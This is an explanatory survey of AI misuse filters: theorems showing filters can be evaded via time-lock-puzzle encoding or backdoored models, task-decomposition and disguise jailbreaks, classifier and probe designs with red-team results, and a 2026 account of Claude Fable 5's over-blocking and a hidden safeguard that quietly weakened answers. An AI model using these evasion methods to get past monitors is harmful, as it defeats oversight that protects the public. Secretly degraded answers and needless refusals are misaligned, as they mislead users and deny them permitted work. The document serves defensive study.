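*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the paper, also gives an argument that covers outputs of limited length. The argument assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that an encoded answer is forbidden if the user can decode it into a forbidden one. For any forbidden answer and any permitted answer, there is a code that turns one into the other. A filter that doesn't know the user's code must therefore permit every output or none.

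This result depends on a very generous assumption about which codes an attacker can use. A code that turns one particular forbidden text into a cake recipe has to contain that text, so a user who could write the code would already have the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and would need a general-purpose code. Simple codes often produce text that looks scrambled, which a filter can notice.

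Their other attack needs no code. A user splits a forbidden task into permitted parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and combines the answers. A student who isn't allowed to have a chatbot write an essay could ask for an outline, then some examples, then help with one paragraph at a time. A filter that checks each conversation separately can't detect that the parts belong together. The attack works only if the user knows how to divide the task and combine the answers, which for some tasks is the hard part.

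A service could look for related requests across conversations. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how well this can work when the attacker uses accounts that the service can't connect. They assumed an ideal monitor with a record of every request and of exactly what each one contributes to a forbidden task. If the attacker can't retry blocked requests, the monitor can still help when ordinary users return under recognisable accounts, because it can treat new accounts more strictly. But if the attacker can retry and the monitor is allowed to block only a small share of ordinary requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100%.

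The team built 91 test tasks that need about four parts each. If the monitor can't tell an attacker's request for a part from an ordinary one, and may block only 1% of such requests, all four parts get through with a probability of about $0.99^4$, or 96%. If the attacker can also retry each blocked part once, and the blocks are independent, this rises to 99.96%. In the experiments, none of ten monitoring policies stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of ordinary requests for the same parts and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests.

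How often people do this is unknown. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that retrieves earlier requests with the same underlying goal, but its experiments don't establish how common such attacks are in real products.

### The theorem on prompt filters

The arguments so far don't depend on how much computing power the filter has, but the proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) does. Companies run filters on every message, so they usually design them to use much less computing power than the protected model. The proof shows that an attacker can exploit this gap if the model is of a suitable kind.

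According to the theorem, for a language model $M$ and a program $G$ that writes innocent prompts, there exist an altered model $M'$ and a program $G'$ that takes a harmful prompt $m$ and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | The security parameter, which sets the size of the numbers used in the cryptography |
| $t$ | A time parameter, roughly the number of steps $M$ can take per token |
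| $\mathrm{poly}(\lambda)$ | Some fixed power of $\lambda$, such as $\lambda^3$ |
| $O$, $\Omega$, $\Theta$ | At most, at least and equal to, ignoring constant factors |
| $o(t^\varepsilon)$ | Growing more slowly than $t^\varepsilon$ |
| $H(G)$ | The entropy of $G$, which measures in bits how varied its prompts are |
| $S_H$ | The set of harmful prompts, each written as a string of $l_m$ bits |
| Advantage | The difference between the shares of prompts from $G'(m)$ and from $G$ that a filter flags |

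With these terms, the theorem is as follows. There is a constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 such that, for

- every $\lambda$ and every $t$ with $\mathrm{poly}(\lambda) \le t \le 2^{O(\lambda)}$,
- every set $S_H$ with $l_m = \Theta(\log\lambda)$ and $\Omega(\log\lambda) \le \log|S_H| \le l_m - \Omega(\log\lambda)$,
- every model $M$ that runs in time $O(t)$ per token, and
- every $G$ that runs in time $\mathrm{poly}(\lambda)$ per token and has $H(G) \ge \mathrm{poly}(\lambda)$,

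there exist a $G'$ that runs in time $\mathrm{poly}(\lambda)$ per token and an $M'$ that runs in time $\mathrm{poly}(\lambda)\cdot O(t)$ per token, with three properties:

1. For every $m$ in $S_H$, the answers of $M'$ to prompts from $G'(m)$ have almost the same distribution as the answers of $M$ to $m$.
2. For a prompt $z$ from $G$, the answers of $M'$ and $M$ have the same distribution with probability $1-\lambda^{-\Omega(1)}$.
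3. If the RSW time-lock puzzle is secure, every filter that runs in time $o(t^\varepsilon)$ has an advantage of at most $\lambda^{-\Omega(1)}$ in telling prompts from $G'(m)$ and $G$ apart.

The filter's advantage is its recall on the hidden attacks minus its false-positive rate on the innocent prompts. The bound on this advantage, $\lambda^{-\Omega(1)}$, shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows, so for large $\lambda$ a filter that flags 1% of the innocent prompts catches only about 1% of the attacks.

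### How the proof hides a request

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the RSW puzzle in 1996 as a way to lock a message for a chosen time. The puzzle's creator multiplies two secret primes to get $n$, picks a number $r$ and asks for $r^{2^t} \bmod n$, the remainder after dividing by $n$. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with $r$ and square $t$ times in a row. Running many processors in parallel doesn't help, because each squaring needs the result of the last. The creator can use the primes to shrink the exponent first. For example, with primes 7 and 11, $r=2$ and $t=10$, a solver squares ten times to reach 16. The creator reduces the exponent, $2^{10}=1{,}024$, to its remainder modulo $(7-1)(11-1)=60$, which is 4, and computes $2^4=16$. Nobody has proved that solvers have no faster method, so the puzzle's security is an assumption.

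To hide a harmful prompt, $G'$ encrypts it with the puzzle's solution as the key, then converts the puzzle and the encrypted prompt into a string of bits that looks random. A language model makes random choices whenever it writes, such as whether to open with "Hello" or "Hi". $G'$ uses its string to make those choices while imitating $G$, so it produces an ordinary-looking prompt. $M'$ recovers the string from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden prompt. Solving the puzzle takes more computation than the filter can do, and without the solution the string looks random. The prompt has to be varied enough to carry the whole string, so a single short question wouldn't work.

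Ball and colleagues also proved versions of the result in which the attack defeats every filter whose running time is polynomial in $\lambda$, even one more powerful than the model. In these versions, $M'$ contains a secret key that the filter lacks. If the attacker also has the secret key, the proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the attacker has only a matching public key, the proof assumes that public-key encryption is secure.

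### The theorem on output filters

A filter that reads the answer has more information, but Ball and colleagues proved a separate limit for it. They model harm as a function that gives every output a number, with zero for harmless outputs. The function represents the output's eventual effects in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

For every sufficiently varied model $M$, there is a model $M'$ with a similar running time and a harm function $\mathcal{H}'$ that rates the outputs of $M'$ as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the outputs of $M$. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model, again assuming that time-lock puzzles are secure. The proof hides a puzzle in the random choices used to generate an ordinary answer, and defines $\mathcal{H}'$ to solve the puzzle and rate the result.

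The proof uses a definition of harm chosen to suit its construction. It shows that an output filter cannot catch some kinds of harm, but it does not show that harmful instructions written in plain language are among them. The researchers point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients.

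### What this means for deployed filters

The theorem on prompt filters doesn't show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT. It concerns a new model, $M'$, built around $M$ to search its prompts for puzzles and obey what it finds. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce this behavior. The theorem is therefore narrower than Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* suggests, since the article presents the result as applying to any system that relies on filters.

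Ball and colleagues concede that $M'$ may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Their result also matters more to an outside body, such as a regulator, that has to filter a model it does not trust and cannot inspect, because a filter that works for every model has to work for $M'$ too.

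The theorem also applies only when the filter uses far less compute than the model. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5 and the model took $10^{12}$ steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps. It would not cover a guard with a hundredth of the model's compute, which could take ten billion. Cryptographers believe that the RSW puzzle allows almost no shortcuts, so a theorem based on a stronger assumption might cover smaller gaps in compute, but this one doesn't establish how little compute a real filter can safely use.

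A lack of computing power also doesn't explain most of the misses described earlier. Karne's indirect requests were in plain English, with nothing to decode. Qwen3Guard's original misses came from learned blind spots, since retraining it without making it larger let it catch most of the ones that Gemma had answered.

Real attackers can still exploit a gap in ability between a filter and its model with much simpler methods. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) revised their paper as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* and added small experiments with two guard models. One guard missed about a third of a set of known jailbreaks and the other missed about four fifths. Encoding the same prompts raised the miss rate in nearly every case. Quanta Magazine reports that another team got encoded requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots, which then decoded and answered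 them. A better filter could read those simple codes, so these attacks show a weakness of particular filters, not the limit in the theorem.

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. Its scientist Apostol Vassilev based it on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof. Like the earlier result, it is limited in scope, since it gives attackers no method for finding the prompts that work. Vassilev recommends continually searching for these prompts and updating the guardrails, so that finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have.

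### Ways around the limits

The puzzle theorem doesn't rule out a filter as capable as the model. A second copy of the protected model could decode whatever the original can, but it would cost much more to run than a small guard. Marinov and Fitzgerald object that a company with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter in the model's place. The objection is good if the company distrusts the model. If it mainly distrusts the users, a second copy is a reasonable check, though it would miss whatever the original misses and wouldn't help against a model with a secret key.

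A probe takes less compute, and it could detect a request after the model has decoded it, whereas the theorem's filter sees only the prompt. The model can also assess its own conversations. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals and that auditors should have it. The theorem doesn't prove that such access is enough, and Karne's probes missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

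If the model replies in plain language, a filter that checks the reply as well as the request can judge the reply without solving the puzzle that encodes the prompt. If the reply is also encoded, the product can block text that the filter can't read, but this will also block some programmers who work with encoded data.

A company could also train the model not to follow instructions it had to decode, or rewrite each prompt before the model sees it to disturb word choices that carry a hidden message. Ball and colleagues proved that rewriting also fails if the attacker can hide the message in a watermark (a statistical signal in a model's word choices) that survives the filter's edits. But no known watermark survives every edit, so a thorough paraphrase might still remove the message, though it could change what the user meant.

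Some products can control actions instead of judging text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it can check every action beforehand and block it. The monitor only has to recognise the next action, not predict what the program will do. For example, it can stop an agent from sending any e-mail, however the attacker worded the request. But someone has to write the list, and it may leave out harmful actions they didn't foresee, as Yang's fixed rules did. The guarantee also doesn't help a chatbot whose only action is to show text, because the monitor would again have to judge what the text means.

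## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a filter rebuilt after expert attacks

Anthropic has described several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a defence it built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It paid people to attack each version and used what they found to redesign the system.

The defence mainly targets the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most questions on a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that someone without expert training would need correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. If that person needs ten answers and each independently has a 60% chance of getting through the filter, all ten get through only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a method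 that works for one question tends to work for the rest.

### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that describes which content to block and which to allow. In a sample on chemistry, the blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turned such rules into training data in four steps:

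1. A language model with no training to refuse wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
2. The team varied these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreak techniques, often several at once. The labels stayed the same.
3. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques wrote new attacks, including some that ran over several messages.
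4. The team added ordinary harmless requests and answers from outside contractors.

A company can cover a new danger by adding a rule and repeating the process, without waiting for people to collect and label real attacks.

The allowed categories supply harmless examples close to the harmful ones, and the team found that classifiers trained without them were less robust. The prototype's training data also included varied versions of both harmful and harmless texts. Karne's experiments suggest that this helps, because a classifier gains little by relying on a style that appears under both labels.

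The team made one exception by training the request classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, or to make an answer unintelligible to anyone who hasn't seen the request. This prevents a common way of evading the answer classifier, but it could also block someone who wants to play a harmless word game.

Recall rose substantially when the team trained classifiers on larger shares of the data, with the false-positive rate held fixed. It also generally rose when the team varied the examples in more ways. Larger classifiers did better too, and when screening requests, they lost less recall on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

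### A classifier for requests and another for answers

The first system used two guard models. One read the request, and the other read only the answer, giving a new score after every token so that the product could stop an answer partway through. If $s_k$ is the raw score after $k$ tokens and $y$ is the label of the complete answer, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell(s_k, y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

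where $\ell$ is the usual training loss, $T$ is the length of the answer, and the last term keeps the model in practice at predicting text. The classifier thus learns to predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful. A product can't resume an answer it has already stopped, so during training the team gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far.

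The two classifiers caught more together than the request classifier did alone. On a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system, 14% of attacks succeeded when Claude had only its training to refuse. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. A model with no training to refuse gave harmful answers to only 16% of these prompts, probably because many attackers had changed their questions so much that they were no longer asking for anything harmful.

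### What the bounty and the public challenge found

Sharma and colleagues tested the prototype through a bounty program with the security company HackerOne. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten CBRN questions. An answer counted as a success if an automated grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in an unrestricted model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report had answers to all ten questions, but nine had answers to more than six.

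However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to use. It showed that a classifier can resist skilled attackers if false alarms don't matter. Many of the best reports also exploited the grader more than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that earned points through volume.

The next version used smaller classifiers, more rules about allowed content and new thresholds. With rules on chemical weapons only, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. With the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is a fairer comparison with the prototype's 44%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

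In automated tests, this version reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The tests included techniques missing from the training data, but the attacks were fixed in advance, so they couldn't adapt to the classifiers. The team also chose its thresholds using its own collection of jailbreaks, which might slightly inflate the result.

People who could adapt did better in a later public challenge, which Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes. Participants faced eight questions about chemical weapons and received feedback from the grader. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

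On seven of the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks were less detailed on average than an unrestricted model's, partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The challenge could also overstate how well users' conversations were protected, because Anthropic used smaller classifiers in its products and aimed for fewer false alarms.

### Judging the answer in the light of the request

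Further attacks on the two-classifier system revealed two gaps. An attacker could scatter the parts of a request through a long, harmless text, so that the request classifier did not flag it and the model combined the parts only in its answer. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer.

As a harmless example, suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a surprise party but to call the party "the audit" and the guests "the accountants". Someone who sees only the answer would take it for office advice, because the code words are defined in the request. When separate classifiers check the request and the answer, neither sees the two together.

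Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which first reads the request alone and then reads the answer alongside it as the answer appears. They trained it with their standard method for request classifiers and added nothing for the new task, so the extra context is a likely cause of any improvement. Size is another possible cause, because the exchange classifier is a larger model than the old answer classifier.

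The team then built two versions that needed less compute and had people attack all four systems. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Attack queries | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
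| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Four attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. No participant got all eight answers from the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

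These numbers are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had eight high-risk attacks, compared with the 18 or 19 expected at the first system's rate. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the rewards and four of the questions before testing the last two systems.

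Disguises also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

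### A cheap check before an expensive one

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. This first stage reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the second stage, which decides whether to refuse them. Because the first stage can't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

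In the third system, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the average is $\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.43$ units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so the obvious way to save more compute was to make the first stage use almost none.

Probes come close to that. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. When the probe is the first stage and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second, the average compute falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure.

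Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two answers may open with the same harmless introduction, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would label the introduction harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push its score towards 0.5. The team instead averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar{s}_t$, and gave each position in the text the weight

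$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_t}}{\sum_j e^{\bar{s}_j}}$$

in the training loss. If the introduction has a raw score of −4 and a later passage has +4, a position in the later passage counts about 3,000 times as much ($e^8$). The probe can then treat the introduction as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the passage with the highest score counts most, so training concentrates on the likeliest false alarm.

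On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers whose work the team had never used for training, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged more harmless scientific requests, however. Combining the two worked better than either one, because their scores were less closely related than those of two text classifiers. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system therefore uses both:

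$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,s_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,s_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a staged system, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second flags 95% of those, the system catches $0.98 \times 0.95$, or about 93%. This weakness matters for wording that hides the harm from the protected model, since Karne's probes missed most of the indirect requests that Gemma answered.

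In a trial that recorded the final system's decisions without enforcing them, it would have refused 0.05% of a month's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the old system refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a smaller improvement than that comparison suggests. The refusal rate also depends partly on the chosen threshold, and Anthropic later accepted more false alarms for Claude Fable 5 to be surer of catching harmful requests.

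### Google's probes on long prompts and conversations

Google reached a similar design for Gemini, in which a probe refers uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary security work. The probes read only the user's side of the conversation. Most were trained on short prompts and conversations but not on very long prompts. The table shows how several designs performed on each type of input. The harmless conversations were about security and resembled attacks.

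| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several messages missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% | 5% |
| Probe that takes the highest single-token scores | 10% | 0% | 21% | 82% | 10% |
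| Probe that takes the highest score in a short window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% | 20% |

Averaging token scores across a long prompt hides a short harmful passage, but taking the highest score can flag a harmless prompt by accident. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a very high score, a prompt of 900,000 such tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one that does. The probe the team selected averages scores over a window of ten tokens, which makes these false alarms much rarer because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together.

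More varied training data also solved the problem of length, but it took 22 times as much compute to train. The window gave nearly the same result without any long training examples.

Both solutions did worse on attacks spread over several messages, which begin innocently and become harmful later. The selected probe missed 26% of these, three times its rate on short attacks, even though the training data included synthetic conversations. The judge missed fewer but flagged more of the harmless conversations. That comparison is rough because, judging by the published rates, the test had only about 61 harmless conversations. Another probe missed just 5% of the attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations, so its low miss rate came mostly from flagging more conversations of both kinds.

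Kramár and colleagues conclude that wide coverage needs both a suitable design and varied training data. They also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Retraining on attacks that people find

Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks and plans to repair the classifiers when they do. According to its 2025 report, an adjustment often takes one to ten days, while a deeper weakness may need months of work on a new design. To find attacks, the company pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, watches public forums and black markets, and checks conversations afterward with larger classifiers. These classifiers can be slower and more expensive to run because no user is waiting for their results.

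Testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks before the report, and Anthropic had a remedy for each. These remedies stop known attacks but don't show how many similar ones remain. The published results also don't isolate the benefit of this retraining, because Anthropic changed the classifiers' models and design between versions as well. Karne's experiments are a better guide to what retraining can do, and they show large gains on the wordings in the new training data and much smaller gains on others.

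Some failures come from programming or configuration errors rather than language, and retraining can't fix them. During the first bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak worked because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the answer classifier had flagged the text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a larger failure, in which a setting meant for internal use turned off blocking and logging for contractors' chats. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search these chats, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

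### When the model assesses its own conversation

In June 2026 Anthropic began using a method that needs no separate classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

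On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they leave out any harmful conversations that both models missed.

*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the training. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote example assessments using the full safety rules, and Claude was trained to imitate them. Claude was then trained in simulated conversations, where it was rewarded for the right format, the right labels and a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

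The method seems to depend more on Claude's general abilities than on examples of each harm. When Anthropic left cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, recall on those subjects hardly fell. Recall also rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. The result on omitted subjects is encouraging because the guards in earlier sections often did badly on subjects or wordings missing from their training data, but it doesn't cover new disguises.

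O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that gets a model to help may also lead it to conclude that it did nothing wrong. With a separate classifier, the attacker at least has to mislead both the model and the classifier. The objection is strongest when the attacker has disguised the harm. If Claude answered because it didn't recognise the request's purpose, it will probably misjudge the exchange for the same reason, unless writing the answer makes the purpose clearer.

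Other jailbreaks, such as giving a model a role to play, get it to help with a request it can still classify as harmful. If asked directly whether the request is harmful, the model could answer correctly even after complying. This is plausible because Mishra and colleagues found that a model's internal signs of harm at the end of a request depended little on whether it then refused.

The overall figure of 78% is inconclusive because it doesn't separate the conversations in which Claude refused from those in which it helped. That distinction matters because Karne's guards did much better on requests that the protected model refused. A test in which self-assessment blocked attacks as they happened is more relevant. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked still did. Attackers who see a block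 can change their wording and try again, so self-assessment may catch more than a third of individual harmful conversations. But the test gives little reason to rely on it as the only defence.

Anthropic therefore uses it mainly to find misuse afterwards, when the attacker gets no sign that a message was flagged. Each night the system groups flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve the company's other classifiers.

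Grouping also makes a false-positive rate of 1% more tolerable. If flags were independent, a customer with 20 harmless conversations in a day would have about a 0.1% chance of getting three or more flags, while a customer with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags. But in practice, false alarms aren't independent. A security company may ask alarming questions all day, and the safety team still has to work out that the company is harmless.

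## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: misses and false alarms in one product

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Over the next six months, the company tightened the model's classifiers once, after researchers got past them, and loosened them twice, after users complained about false alarms. Fable 5 was the first widely available model in Mythos, Anthropic's most capable class. Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model only to selected organisations that defend important software, because the model's skills could also help attackers.

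### A launch with deliberately broad classifiers

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Vetted security organisations got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers.

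Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so it could release the model quickly, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified blocks and counts sessions instead of requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If every session had 20 requests and the classifiers flagged them independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

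The average also combines subjects with very different results. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
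| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, another asked how many phases can exist together in a mixture of three substances, and a third asked how long the body takes to restore phosphocreatine, a muscle fuel, after hard exercise. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5 blocked four more questions in school biology than in virology. The test's author emphasized this gap, but it is weak evidence that the true rates differ, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if they were equal.

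Anthropic had set Fable 5 to hand over most requests about biology and chemistry, whether or not they looked dangerous, so a classifier that flags the giraffe question may be applying this rule correctly. Resemblance to dangerous text, which explains many false alarms from injection detectors, therefore only partly explains the false alarms here. More training examples labelled by the same rule wouldn't have helped, so Anthropic had to change the rule.

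The blocks also made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Artificial Analysis found Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of its tasks, while the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported about 35%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and at 55.6% when every block counted as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

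### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 had one more safeguard, for requests about developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, drew attention to a passage about it in the system card, Anthropic's document on a model's tests and protections. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Anthropic could weaken the answers by modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations or making small changes to its parameters, and it would not tell the user.

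Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so it might not have been rare for them. If those organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. The share would have been lower if they sent more requests than average.

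According to Fortune (2026), critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or admit that it won't. A researcher given a weakened answer without being told might rely on it, and would not know to rephrase the question or switch to another model.

In a statement that Willison reproduced on 11 June, Anthropic defended hiding the safeguard. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. A hidden one can be narrower, which Anthropic said allowed a quick release with very few false positives. The reasoning is that an attacker who sees a block can keep rewording the request until it passes, so the developer also has to block many similar wordings, including harmless ones. When the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the model held back, which is slow and uncertain.

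Earlier experiments partly support this. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker that read the target's responses and needed far fewer tries than an older method. Li and colleagues found no clear benefit from hiding a classifier's scores, but their attacker could still see each decision. Anthropic's safeguard hid the decisions too.

However, secrecy also makes false alarms harder to find, because users can't complain about a block they don't notice. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked that the hidden safeguard rarely affected the wrong people. Attackers also can't tell when they are flagged by the self-assessments that Anthropic uses to find misuse afterwards. But these self-assessments leave the answer unchanged, so a mistaken flag doesn't mislead the user.

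Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that this might make Fable 5 refuse more queries, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic apologizes for invisible Claude Fable guardrails*. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether.

### The jailbreak and the withdrawal

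On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

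Anthropic considered the miss minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It attributed the limited damage to a "safety margin", meaning that the cybersecurity classifiers block many probably harmless requests as well as harmful and ambiguous ones, so an attacker who gets a little past the boundary reaches nothing dangerous.

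Suppose we could rate requests from 0 to 100 for danger, that real harm begins at 70, and that a jailbreak makes every request look 20 points safer than it is. A classifier that blocks everything above 65 would then pass requests rated up to 85, including many harmful ones. If it blocked everything above 40, the same jailbreak would get requests through only up to 60. But it would also block harmless requests rated between 40 and 65, and a jailbreak that made requests look 50 points safer would still get harmful ones through.

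Anthropic's comparison with other models covers only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, so it doesn't show how much the method could have yielded with more work. Before the launch, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period.

The company has since proposed grading jailbreaks so that developers and governments can agree on which ones are urgent. The grade would depend on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of task the method works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion.

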